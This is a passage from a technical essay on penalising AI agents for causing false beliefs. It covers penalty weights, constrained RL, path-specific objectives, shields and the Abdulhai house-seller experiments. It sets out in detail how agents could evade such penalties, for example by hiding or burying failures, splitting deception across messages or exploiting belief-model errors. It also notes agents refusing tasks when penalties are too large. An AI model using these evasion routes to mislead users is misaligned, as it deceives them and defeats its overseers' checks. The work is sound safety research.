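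All these thresholds assume that the agent knows the installation failed. Suppose instead that it gives success a probability of 0.25 and its wording can produce any belief in the user. The agent then does best to leave her 55 per cent sure of success under squared error with λ at 16.7, and 50 per cent sure under the log score with λ at 10. Raising λ to 100 lowers these figures to 30 and 27 per cent respectively. Under absolute error, which rewards overconfidence, the agent does best to convince her of success when λ is below 20 and of failure when it is above 20. No finite weight makes the agent pass on exactly 25 per cent, because part of its reward always rises with her estimate.

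Changing the task reward has a much larger effect than changing the measure. If the agent's reward is the true return and showing the error lowers that reward by 0.1, for instance by using computing time, the agent gains only 0.1 by hiding the error. With absolute error, a weight above 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, is enough to outweigh that gain. This is a sixtieth of the weight needed when the agent is rewarded for the user's estimate. With the true return as the reward, the squared error and the log score also lead the agent to pass on its actual uncertainty, apart from the effect of any small loss of reward from doing so.

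The effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the task reward and on how the designer combines errors. If a training program divides task rewards by 5, λ must also be divided by 5 to keep the same balance. If D averages over five facts instead of summing them, a false belief about one fact adds a fifth as much to the penalty, and the threshold for λ rises from 10 to 50.

### When the weight is too large

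The weight λ can also be too large, because honest work can leave false beliefs when people skim or misread reports. Suppose an honest attempt at a task is worth 5 more to the agent than doing nothing, before the penalty, and even the clearest report leaves the user with an average absolute error of 0.2. Above λ = 5/0.2 = 25, the agent does better by refusing the task. With a reward based on her estimate, λ must therefore be between 10 and 25. If the report left an error of 0.5, the upper limit would fall to 10 and no weight would work. With the true return as the reward, the lower limit is only 0.17, so the range of workable weights is much wider.

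A large weight also makes an agent sacrifice too much of the user's reward to provide proof, as in overjustification. If producing a long log lowers her reward by 1 and her error by 0.05, the agent will produce it whenever λ is above 20. The designer can find both limits before training by scoring a set of honest and misleading reports for the same tasks and checking which earn more at each weight.

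### When to charge

A conversation or a long task gives the designer several moments at which to measure the error. Let d₀ be the user's error before the agent acts and d_t her error after step t, up to the last step T. The designer could charge for the error at every step, for the error at the end, or for each change. Adding up the changes gives

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_{T−1}) = d_T − d₀

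because everything in between cancels. Abdulhai and colleagues, who compute their reward when the dialogue ends, note this equivalence for their own measure. As the agent can't influence d₀, charging for changes creates the same incentives as charging at the end.

Suppose the user's belief about a failed installation starts with an error of 0.5, and the agent then takes five steps. The table gives each scheme's penalty in units of λ and adds a fourth scheme that penalises increases in error but does not reward corrections.

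| What the agent does | Every step | At the end | Each change | Increases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her at once | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Misleads her, then corrects it at step 5 | 2.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Misleads her throughout | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tells her at once, then misleads her at step 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Under the end and change schemes, a false belief that the agent corrects in time carries no net penalty. If the user grades the work at step 3, the agent can earn 6 for the false impression and still end with no penalty by correcting it at step 5. If she runs her own program at step 3, the correction arrives after she has wasted the run. Penalising only increases in false belief is worse still, because an agent that has misled her gains nothing by correcting the belief.

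Penalising false beliefs at every step covers temporary ones, but a false belief caused at the very end is penalised for only one step. The weight therefore still has to exceed 10, and at that weight a lasting false belief incurs five times the penalty of a late one. The scheme also encourages an agent to interrupt the user with constant updates, or to finish early so that fewer steps count. A sensible compromise is to penalise the error in her beliefs whenever she decides or grades something, and again at the end.

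Penalising each change still has a practical advantage, because it helps the learning algorithm identify which of ten messages misled the listener, which a single penalty at the end doesn't. But it requires an estimate of her beliefs after every message, while a penalty at the end needs only two estimates, or one if the designer drops d₀. The two schemes also stop being equivalent if later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.6 that the agent creates at step 1 and removes at step 5 leaves a net penalty of about 0.19λ, because the reward for removing the error is discounted more than the penalty for creating it.

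The starting point must be a belief that the agent has not yet influenced. Suppose the program first measures the user's error after she reads the log but before she reads the agent's summary. An agent that wrote the log can raise her error to 0.6 by hiding the failure there, and then earn a credit of 0.6λ for its honest summary.

### Dividing by the length of the conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of utterances, n, so longer conversations need a larger weight, λ. Suppose a user starts with a correct belief and an agent gains 6 by raising her error to 0.6. If λ is 12 and the agent misleads her in one message, the penalty is 7.2, which outweighs the gain. If the agent spreads the deception over two messages, the penalty falls to 3.6 and the agent comes out 2.4 ahead. To deter it in a conversation of n messages, λ has to exceed 10n. Abdulhai and colleagues'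 house sellers speak at most ten times, so the agent can shrink the penalty at most tenfold, and a λ above 100 would deter it in even the longest conversation.

The effect is smaller when the user starts out wrong, because the agent then earns a credit for correcting her. Dividing by n makes that credit largest in a short conversation. If her initial error is 0.5, an agent that tells her the truth in one message earns 0.5λ. A weight of 12 is then enough to make honesty score higher than misleading her, however long the misleading conversation lasts. The division is therefore mainly a problem when the user's beliefs start out true or when the task needs a long conversation anyway. Dividing by a fixed number, such as the number of facts, removes the problem.

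### Charging for change instead of falsity

Some things an agent can change in a person, such as tastes, have no true value to compare them with. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study systems that choose what users see and can change their tastes by doing so. A system trained to maximise engagement over time gains by shifting users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They propose choosing some "safe" preferences and penalising the system for moving users away from them. As safe preferences, they use both those a user had at the start and the "natural" ones she would have developed if shown random selections.

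They measure the distance between present and safe preferences as a difference in engagement. If a user's engagement with an item is 3 under her present preferences but would have been 1 under the safe ones, the distance is 2. Their training objective gives equal weight to engagement under present, initial and natural preferences. Apart from a constant factor, this equals engagement under present preferences minus a third of the distance to the initial preferences and a third of the distance to the natural ones.

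In the experiment, simulated users made ten choices each. The designers made users more predictable in certain regions of taste, so that a system would gain by moving them there. These are the average totals over 1,000 users for systems trained with reinforcement learning:

| Engagement measured by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
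| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Users of the first system got no value from what they chose, judged by their original tastes. The penalty mostly fixed this, but it cut ordinary engagement by 30 per cent. That is a larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly lower" suggests, and a company paid for engagement would notice it.

Carroll and colleagues also tested whether the method works when nobody knows how users change. They replaced the simulated users with a model trained on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten interactions each. The system trained on this model still reached a sum of 15.52 when tested with the simulated users. However, using the model for evaluation inflated the score of the system without a penalty from 6.33 to 8.91 and shrank the penalised system's advantage from 9.7 to 6.0. A designer who relied on such estimates would underestimate the harm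 and might set the penalty's weight too low. These tests were all simulated, and Carroll and colleagues warn that real users' preferences may change in more complicated ways.

A penalty on changing beliefs would discourage the agent from informing people. If the user is 60 per cent sure that a failed installation succeeded, an honest report moves her belief by 0.6 and incurs a penalty of 7.2 at λ = 12, while silence incurs none. Carroll and colleagues see the same danger for preferences. They warn against a system that "actively tries to keep the user preferences static", so they add the natural baseline to the initial one. Penalising falsity is clearly better wherever someone can establish the truth. A penalty on change may be the only one available for tastes and values, or for disputed questions where nobody can supply φ.

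### Ways round the penalty

An agent will learn whatever behaviour avoids the penalty most easily, which may not be honesty. For example, it can admit that the installation failed but suggest that the user's old hardware was to blame, when the agent had typed the wrong command. If the designer's list covers only whether the installation succeeded, the agent isn't penalised for this false belief. The designer could keep a longer list and draw a random sample of facts to score after the agent has written its report. With five facts drawn from twenty, each is scored a quarter of the time, so the weight has to rise from 10 to 40 to keep the expected penalty the same. Sampling covers only the facts that someone thought to list, which is a reason to include the user's estimate of the overall return as well.

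If the penalty covers only increases in the user's error, the agent can gain by keeping her ignorant. If she gives success a probability of 0.5 beforehand and 0.6 after seeing an empty log, her error rises by only 0.1, and it takes a weight of 60 to deter the agent. If she had started at 0.6, no weight would be enough. The penalty should instead compare her belief with the one she would have after a short standard report of the facts that the agent must disclose. Silence then adds 0.6 to her error, and the weight needed falls back to 10. The true answer should come from a test that doesn't depend on the agent's records. Otherwise, the agent can avoid the penalty by never checking whether the installation worked.

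Training can also lead the agent to exploit errors in the belief model. Suppose an agent has 100 ways to phrase a misleading report, all of which leave the user 60 per cent sure of success. The model's estimates of her belief scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations too low, at 0.35. At λ = 12, the agent then gains a reward of 6 for that phrasing and loses only 4.2 to the penalty, even though the weight is high enough to deter the report if the model is accurate. Because the model's average error is zero, a test on ordinary reports would not reveal the problem. Using several models and basing the penalty on the highest estimate makes such phrasings harder to find. Retesting the models with people who have read the trained agent's reports also helps.

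Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can overstate deception when a listener reads too much into a minor cue, and understate it when a listener resists changing her mind. They don't consider this a problem in their own experiments because the listener was rational, but a designer can't assume that real users will be.

Finally, the agent could bury the failure on line 212 of a 300-line report. A belief model that assumes the reader sees every line would give no penalty, because she would know about the failure. If only one reader in five gets that far and the others remain 60 per cent sure of success, the average belief in success is 0.48, which earns the agent a reward of 4.8. The model should include the chance that she reads each line, or estimate what she would believe after the minute or so she would actually spend reading. At λ = 12 the penalty is then 5.8, which is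 more than the agent gains by burying the failure. A small penalty for each line would also help, and would discourage the needless proof that a large λ encourages.

### Whether the size of the penalty matters

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, make a claim that would undermine all these calculations. They hold that strategic deception depends on the structure of an agent's beliefs "rather than the magnitude of objective penalties or external risks". In their model, an honest action pays V_H. A deceptive one pays V_S if it succeeds and V_F if someone catches the agent. The agent doesn't know the chance of being caught, and can only consider values within a certain range, whatever evidence it sees. It prefers honesty if it puts that chance above

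p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F)

The agent always deceives if the whole range lies below p_critical and is always honest if the whole range lies above it. If p_critical falls inside the range and the true risk exceeds p_critical, honesty is stable, but the agent may still return to deception.

However, the formula includes the penalty V_F. In the paper's experiment, the reward was 10 for honesty and 100 for successful deception. The table applies the paper's theorem to the three ranges of belief tested in the experiment, first with the original penalty of −100 and then with two larger ones, assuming the true risk is above p_critical.

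| V_F | p_critical | Believes 0 to 0.1 | Believes 0.1 to 0.6 | Believes 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.45 | Deceives | May deceive | Honest |
| −400 | 0.18 | Deceives | May deceive | Honest |
| −900 | 0.09 | May deceive | Honest | Honest |

The theory therefore implies that a large enough penalty makes the middle agent reliably honest and gives the overconfident one a reason to stop. The theorem shows that the exact chance of detection makes little difference once it is above p_critical.

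The experiment doesn't support the broader claim either. Xu and colleagues gave six language models system prompts that described the risk as low, high or uncertain, and varied the actual chance of detection from 0 to 1. The models told to expect little risk deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, and those told to expect a high risk almost never did. But V_F stayed at −100 throughout, so the results don't show how the size of a penalty affects deception. The models may also have treated the prompts as instructions about how to behave. And they learned only from the last ten rounds in their context, not from training that changed their weights.

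The model does affect the choice of λ, because no scorer catches every false belief. If the scorer catches a hidden failure with probability c, the threshold of 10 becomes 10/c, or 50 when it catches one in five. Raising the weight to 50 also makes honest agents' penalties for false alarms five times as large, so a better scorer is preferable where the designer can build one. Training by trial and error responds to the penalties the agent receives, whatever the agent believes about them. After training, an agent that can reason about detection may instead act on its own estimate of c, and if that estimate is zero, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

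## Constraining the agent instead of charging it

An agent that is penalised for causing false beliefs will still cause one when the gain exceeds the penalty. At a weight of 12, raising the user's error by 0.6 reduces the agent's reward by 7.2, so it won't hide a failed installation for a gain of 6, but it will for a gain of 60. A designer who doesn't want to weigh false beliefs against reward can instead limit the total falsity, train the agent as though its messages could not change anyone's beliefs, or reject any policy that fails a check for deception.

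### A limit on average falsity

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent maximises one quantity while keeping others within limits. Here it would maximise its average task reward subject to

average D(φ, b) ≤ d

where d is the highest average falsity that the designer will accept. The usual training method turns the limit back into a weighted reward, the *Lagrangian*:

average task reward − λ(average D − d)

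The weight λ is now a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the training program adjusts it after each batch of episodes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(average D in the batch − d))

The weight rises when the agent causes more falsity than the limit allows and falls when it causes less. The step size η sets how fast the weight changes.

Suppose hiding a failed installation adds 6 to the agent's reward and raises the user's error from 0 to 0.6, so the agent does better by hiding it whenever λ is below 10. Let d be 0.06 and η be 5. Starting from zero, λ rises by 2.7 a batch and reaches 10.8 after four batches. The agent then reports its failures, and λ falls by 0.3 a batch until it drops below 10. The agent then hides failures for one batch, which pushes λ back above 10, and the cycle repeats. In the long run the agent hides failures in one batch out of ten, so the average error is 0.06, equal to d.

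The designer never had to work out the threshold of 10. If the program divided all task rewards by 5, the multiplier would settle around 2 without anyone changing it. But it is less clear which policy to release. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent whose weights keep adjusting meets its limits in the long run and earns nearly the best possible reward. This guarantee covers the whole run, not the policy at any one moment. If training stops when λ is 9.9, users get an agent that hides every failure.

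Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the weights after training, which here would mean measuring users' errors in deployment. For false beliefs, an easier solution is to release a version trained at a weight above 10. That version hides nothing and stays well within the limit. This doesn't work for some other constraints. In the paper's example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed weights can ensure that it does. If one region has the higher weight, the robot gains by avoiding the other, and if the weights are equal, visiting only one region scores as well as visiting both.

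*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best choice of multipliers gives the same optimal value as the original constrained problem, provided that some policy stays strictly within every limit. But the optimal policy may not be one the designer wants. In the earlier task, even the clearest report leaves an error of 0.2, and an honest attempt is worth 5 more to the agent than refusing. If d is 0.1, the multiplier rises to about 25 and the agent refuses half its tasks. The designer should therefore measure the error that honest reports leave before choosing d.

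A limit on an average still lets the agent deceive where it gains most. Suppose that among 100 failed installations, hiding 99 of them would earn the agent 6 each and hiding the last would earn 60. With d at 0.06, the agent can hide ten, and it will start with the one worth 60. So the limit alone does not prevent the high-stakes deception that made the penalty unattractive. A separate limit for high-stakes tasks, with its own multiplier, would help. Missed deceptions also weaken the limit. If the scorer catches one hidden failure in five, the agent can hide half of the failures while the measured average stays at 0.06, though the true average is 0.3.

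Safe RLHF already applies a version of this method to language models. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then maximises the first score while using an adjustable multiplier to limit the average of the second. A designer could replace the harmfulness score with a measure of false belief. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates text.

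Some work that uses the word "constrained" applies a fixed penalty. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a simulated cleaner that can cover dirt instead of removing it. The cleaner loses a fixed amount, λ, each time it covers dirt, and again if it ends an episode still carrying some. The paper also notes a difficulty that an adjustable weight would share. Covering dirt takes one action, while cleaning properly means finding the dirt, picking it up, carrying it to a bin and depositing it. An agent that explores at random will therefore discover how to cover dirt long before it discovers how to clean, and penalising the first does not teach it the second.

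### Causal diagrams and deception

Both a penalty and a limit on falsity need the true answer. A different approach is to look at why the agent would want to change the belief at all. The smallest useful causal diagram has three nodes:

message → belief → choice

If someone fixed the user's belief by other means, such as showing her a certified log, the message would no longer affect her choice. If the agent's reward depends on that choice, the belief lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward, so the agent may gain by controlling it. But *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a path doesn't guarantee an incentive. For instance, the user might ignore the message.

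A *structural causal game* extends the diagram to several players, each with decisions and utilities. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use it to define three terms by how players behave:

- A player *believes* a proposition if she acts as though she knew it was true, and would have acted differently had she known it was false.
- A player *intends* to influence something if that influence was the reason for the decision. Had the effect been in place already, the player would have decided differently.
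- A sender *deceives* a target about a proposition if the sender intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the sender does not believe it.

In their main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The defender gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

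Suppose the target attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 for defending and 1 for retreating, so the defender does best to defend whether it is strong or weak. The target then always sees a defence, so she does best never to attack. When the defender is weak, all three conditions hold. The defender intends to influence the target's decision, because it would have retreated if she were going to hold back anyway. The target acts as though the defender were strong, because she would have attacked if she had known it was weak. The defender does not act as though it were strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak.

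This definition differs from the calibrated-belief view of Emmons and colleagues. A target who knows the defender's policy correctly assigns a probability of 0.9 to the defender being strong, so by their account the defender withholds information but does not deceive her. Ward and colleagues say she holds a false belief because she acts as though she were certain. They acknowledge that an all-or-nothing notion of belief may be less precise than a continuous measure, and that behaviour may not reveal what a player believes or intends.

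The definition also excludes accidents. If a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield and noise garbles the signal, the other submarine is misled but not deceived. A tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call doesn't deceive the player. *The Reasons that Agents Act* refines the test of intention for cases with several motives. An agent might hide a failure both to get a better grade and to save time, either of which would be reason enough alone. If the grade were guaranteed, the agent would still hide the failure to save time, so a test of one outcome at a time would miss its intention to influence the grade. The refined definition is based on the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative action just as good.

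### Training as though the message could not change the belief

If an agent deceives in order to influence a decision, a designer can remove the motive. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. The agent's score for an action leaves out whatever the action achieves through the delicate part. For a message m, it is

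U(m, B₀)

where U is the agent's utility and B₀ is the belief the user would have had after some default message. The real message may still change her mind, but the agent gets no credit for that in training.

They illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can knock them into a river. An ordinary agent knocks the person in. An agent trained as though the person would stay on the path takes the long way, but it still responds to real changes. When the experimenters made 10 per cent of its actions random, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then used the short way, since the path was now clear.

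For the defender game, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) removes the arrow from the defender's action to the target's decision. With the target's decision fixed, the defender's action affects only the reward of 1 for choosing the action that suits its type, so a weak defender learns to retreat. Its honesty depends on that reward, however. If a weak defender were indifferent between the two actions, training would not favour honesty, and if it slightly preferred to defend, it would still mislead the target, despite having no incentive to.

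The method needs care when the reward is a human's judgement. If the agent's whole reward is the user's estimate, freezing her belief freezes the reward too, and the agent gets the same amount for installing CUDA as for doing nothing. The designer has to separate the work's effect on the reward from the report's. One way is to reward the agent with the grade she would give after reading a standard log of the work, written by a program that the agent can't edit. The agent is then still rewarded for doing the work, but not for shaping the report. Since the designer already has that log, it would make sense to show it to her.

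Computing the score also requires a causal model of the task. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify these effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. For B₀, they suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or holding that part at its present value.

### Misleading without a motive

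Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a simulated recommender system in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in their tastes, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent extra training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did even when the system recommended items at random.

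Beliefs about an agent's work are unlikely to be stable in this sense. A short log that omits errors misleads many readers, no matter why it is short. In an example from the 2022 paper by Ward and colleagues, an AI is rewarded for precise predictions of the position of a diamond in a vault. It gives them in coordinates that its human overseer can't understand, so she has to guess whether the diamond is there. Nothing she does affects the AI's reward, so there is no path from her actions to the reward that could be cut. Their 2022 definition, which did not require intention, counts this as an incentive to deceive, while the 2023 definition counts it as a side effect.

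*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broad notion of incentive for this reason. Under this notion, an objective creates an incentive to influence people if successfully optimising it will change them, even where a causal diagram would class the change as accidental. This seems the more useful notion for choosing an objective, since the user is equally misled whether or not the change is accidental.

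### Shielding and the first experiments

A *shield* monitors an agent and replaces unsafe behaviour with something safe. Sahbane and colleagues apply one to whole policies during training:

1. Start with a reference policy known to be honest.
2. Find a policy that earns more.
3. Go through every possible setting of the game and test whether the new policy meets Ward and colleagues' three conditions for deception.
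4. If it never does, make it the new reference. Otherwise, keep the old one.

They compared this with path-specific training in the defender game and a second game. In the second game, a sender sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and signals a number to a target, who bets on what the sender saw. The sender usually gains when the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if she bets on the next number up. Even if the sender signals falsely in those cases, the signal is right nine times in ten, so the target does best to trust it.

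Sahbane and colleagues report only whether each trained agent was deceptive and whether its reward was optimal, but the averages follow from the rules of the games:

| Training | Defender's reward | Target decides correctly, defender game | Target bets correctly, number game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Path-specific | 2.8 | 100% | 33% |
| Shielding | 2.8 | 100% | 100% |

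Path-specific training fails in the number game because the sender can earn a reward only by influencing the bet. With that path removed, the sender learns nothing and the target has to guess. She would have done far better with the deceptive sender. An agent whose job is to teach, warn or advise would fail in the same way, because true information reaches people by the same path as false information.

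These are early results from games small enough to solve by hand. Each lasts one step, and the target's policy never changes. The number game has six settings, so the shield can check them all, but a task with 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million. Checking a random sample takes less computation but is less reliable. If a policy deceives in one setting in a thousand, a check of a thousand random settings will miss the deception 37 per cent of the time. A shield also needs an honest policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues don't know whether the procedure will reliably find good policies in larger problems.

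Work on language models has mostly used rewards and penalties instead of constraints. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), Ward and co-workers reduced strategic deception in language models through reinforcement learning with truthfulness evaluations such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This method rewards true statements but does not remove the path through the listener's belief. Abdulhai and colleagues later penalised the agent for causing false beliefs.

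Researchers have developed the idea of removing incentives further in other areas. *Human Control* (2023) shows that one proposal for safe shutdown is a special case of a path-specific objective. Under this proposal, the agent prepares for a shutdown instruction but ignores its own influence on whether the instruction comes. In *MONA* (2025), training gives the agent no incentive to control anything beyond the current step, so it would have no reason to win a user's trust now to exploit later. But its reward includes an overseer's approval of the current step, so it can still gain by making that step look better than it was.

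### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how they treat an agent that misleads by accident. For example, an agent might leave a failure out of its summary only because a short summary saves computing time.

| Method | Needs the true answer | Acts on accidental false beliefs | A large gain can outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on average falsity | Yes | Yes | Within the limit |
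| Path-specific objective | No | No | Not if the gain comes through the belief |
| Shield with Ward and colleagues' test | Yes | No | Only if the check misses it |

A penalty on false beliefs covers accidental ones, but someone has to know the truth to apply it. For an installation agent, whose results a program can test, a penalty or a limit is the better choice. The limit is easier to set when the designer knows how much error is tolerable but not how large the agent's gains will be. A path-specific objective removes the agent's incentive to influence beliefs, though the agent can still leave people badly misinformed. It suits disputed questions and matters of taste, where nobody can supply the true answer, as long as informing people isn't the agent's job. A shield makes most sense where there are few cases to check and a plain standard report can serve as the fallback. It would also catch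 accidents if its test didn't require intention.

A designer can also combine a path-specific objective with a penalty. The objective should cut the path from the agent's report through the user's belief to the agent's grade. It must keep the path from her belief to the penalty, because that path gives the agent its reason to inform her. In the installation example, hiding a failure then no longer earns the agent 6 in higher grades. The penalty only has to outweigh small savings such as computing time, so the penalty's weight can be much lower.

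## Training language models with the penalty and testing the result

A penalty that works for an ideal learner may fail with a language model, which learns by trial and error from noisy scores. In the closest test so far, a 2025 experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to sell houses and rewarded it for leaving buyers with accurate beliefs.

### Training a house seller

One language model plays the seller, who knows the five facts about the house. Another plays the unsuspecting buyer, who has one of 32 possible combinations of preferences about the same features. When the conversation ends, the belief misalignment score serves as a training signal for the seller.

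The experiment compared several training methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the seller to imitate the next line in recorded dialogues, and a filtered version uses only selected dialogues. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) takes outputs labelled good or bad and makes the good ones more likely. REINFORCE has the model hold new conversations and makes its messages in high-scoring ones more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does the same but limits how far the model can move in one update. The training data were about 9,700 pairs, each apparently a conversation so far and the seller's next line, with another 2,400 for evaluation. These are the results, with standard deviations:

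| Model and training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned, told to be truthful | 0.45 ± 0.25 | 0.75 ± 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 ± 0.25 | 0.33 ± 0.15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
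| KTO for task reward | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| KTO for low misalignment | 0.39 ± 0.27 | 0.28 ± 0.20 |
| KTO for both | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.20 |
| REINFORCE for low misalignment | 0.41 ± 0.23 | 0.20 ± 0.17 |
| PPO for low misalignment | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

PPO produced the lowest misalignment. The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the paper's headline reduction of 77.6 per cent, which also appears in the abstract of a later version, *Deception in Dialogue*. According to the main text, training started from the base model, but an appendix gives the instruction-tuned model instead. The discrepancy matters little, because the reduction from the base model's 0.42 is still 74 per cent.

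Filtered fine-tuning is the most attractive of the simpler methods. Its misalignment score was about half the instruction-tuned model's, and it kept the task reward at 0.52. Instructing models to be truthful was unreliable. It lowered Gemma's misalignment score from 0.40 to 0.33 but raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's from 0.68 to 0.75.

### The reward behind the best result

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the reward as one that "jointly encourages task success and penalizes deceptive behavior". But the run names and the results table's caption indicate that the reward in the PPO and REINFORCE runs was based on belief misalignment alone. The project page also lists three separate aims: raising the task reward, lowering misalignment, and doing both. Only one run, which used KTO, trained for both, and the paper doesn't report the weight given to each.

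The score of 0.11 therefore comes from a seller that had nothing to gain by lying. When there is no task reward to outweigh, a penalty of any size gives the seller a reason to be honest, so this run cannot show how large λ needs to be. It does show that a language model can learn to inform a simulated buyer when that is its only goal.

The three KTO runs come closer to testing a penalty. Training for task reward alone gave a misalignment of 0.44, and adding the belief measure lowered this by a third, to 0.29, with no loss of task reward. But the run trained only for task reward scored 0.40 on it, well below the untrained model's 0.52, so the seller had not learned to sell, by deception or otherwise. This makes it an easier test of the penalty than one in which training for task reward works.

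### Whether honesty cost the seller anything

PPO's task reward is a quarter below that of the instruction-tuned model, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that there was no "significant sacrifice to task performance". Honesty may not be the cause, because all five runs with KTO, REINFORCE and PPO ended between 0.39 and 0.41, including the one trained only for task reward. Something these runs had in common seems to have lowered their task reward. A PPO run trained only for task reward would help to show whether honesty contributed to the drop, but the table doesn't include one.

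Even so, a designer should expect an honest seller to lose some sales. Suppose a buyer comes to the showing if she believes the house matches at least three of her five preferences. For any house, 16 of the 32 kinds of buyer have that many matches, and an honest seller attracts only those 16. A seller who tells every buyer what she wants to hear attracts all 32, but the other 16 make a wasted trip.

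A seller could also attract 16 kinds of buyer by persuading 8 kinds whom the house suits and misleading 8 kinds whom it doesn't suit. This seller would have the same total as the honest one but would serve both groups worse. The total therefore cannot show whether a loss of task reward is a defect. The designer has to count suited and unsuited buyers separately, and treat only the loss of suited buyers as a defect.

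The published task reward does not allow this. It can't be a simple count of showings, because buyers agreed to a showing in only 19 per cent of the house dialogues that Abdulhai and colleagues generated, while the average reward was 0.53.

### How far to trust the scores

The paper doesn't explain how it rescaled its scores, so we can't be sure how many false beliefs a score of 0.11 represents. The score is more likely to be the share of the buyer's five beliefs that are false at the end than a measure of change in which 0.5 means no change. If so, PPO would have reduced the average from about 2.5 false beliefs to about 0.5, which would be a large improvement. If the score measured change, the average buyer would have ended with 3.9 fewer false beliefs than she started with. But a buyer with random beliefs about five yes-or-no facts starts with only 2.5 false ones on average, and the paper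 says that its scenarios cover all possible starting beliefs.

The improvement need not be due to chance, despite the wide spreads. If the spreads describe differences between dialogues, a few hundred dialogues are enough to estimate PPO's average to within about 0.02. The spreads suggest that some buyers did much worse than average. For example, a mean of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.21 would result if 78 per cent of dialogues scored 0 and the rest scored 0.51, slightly worse than the instruction-tuned model's average. The spreads don't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training.

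The prompting experiments raise a more serious doubt. Eight models played the seller, both with instructions to lie to the buyer and with instructions to be honest. Five had a higher misalignment score when told to be honest. The largest instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models overcompensate, for example by adding too many disclaimers, and that safety training makes some resist the instruction to lie.

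That may explain part of the pattern. But if 0.75 is the share of false beliefs, buyers were wrong about three facts in four after talking to a model instructed to be honest. It seems more likely that the measure misestimated their beliefs. Its correlation with human ratings is some evidence against such an error, although only 15 of the 60 rated dialogues were about houses. The same measure provided both the training reward and the final score, so any such error affects both, and the seller may have learned to exploit it.

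The training may also have used a single house. According to an appendix, the experimenters kept the facts fixed while generating conversations about a small, noisy house with a garage and a basement but no backyard. One of the worked examples describes a different house, so the facts may not always have been fixed. If most of the training dialogues were about one house, the seller could lower its penalty by memorising that description, and would then give a buyer five false answers about a house with the opposite features. Testing the seller on held-out dialogues about the same house would not reveal this.

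The result is best read as showing that the method can run and can greatly improve its own score. It comes from one task, with a simulated listener and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so they might learn to sell honestly more quickly, or they might be better at finding phrases that fool the belief estimator.

### Rewarding a reader's accurate forecasts

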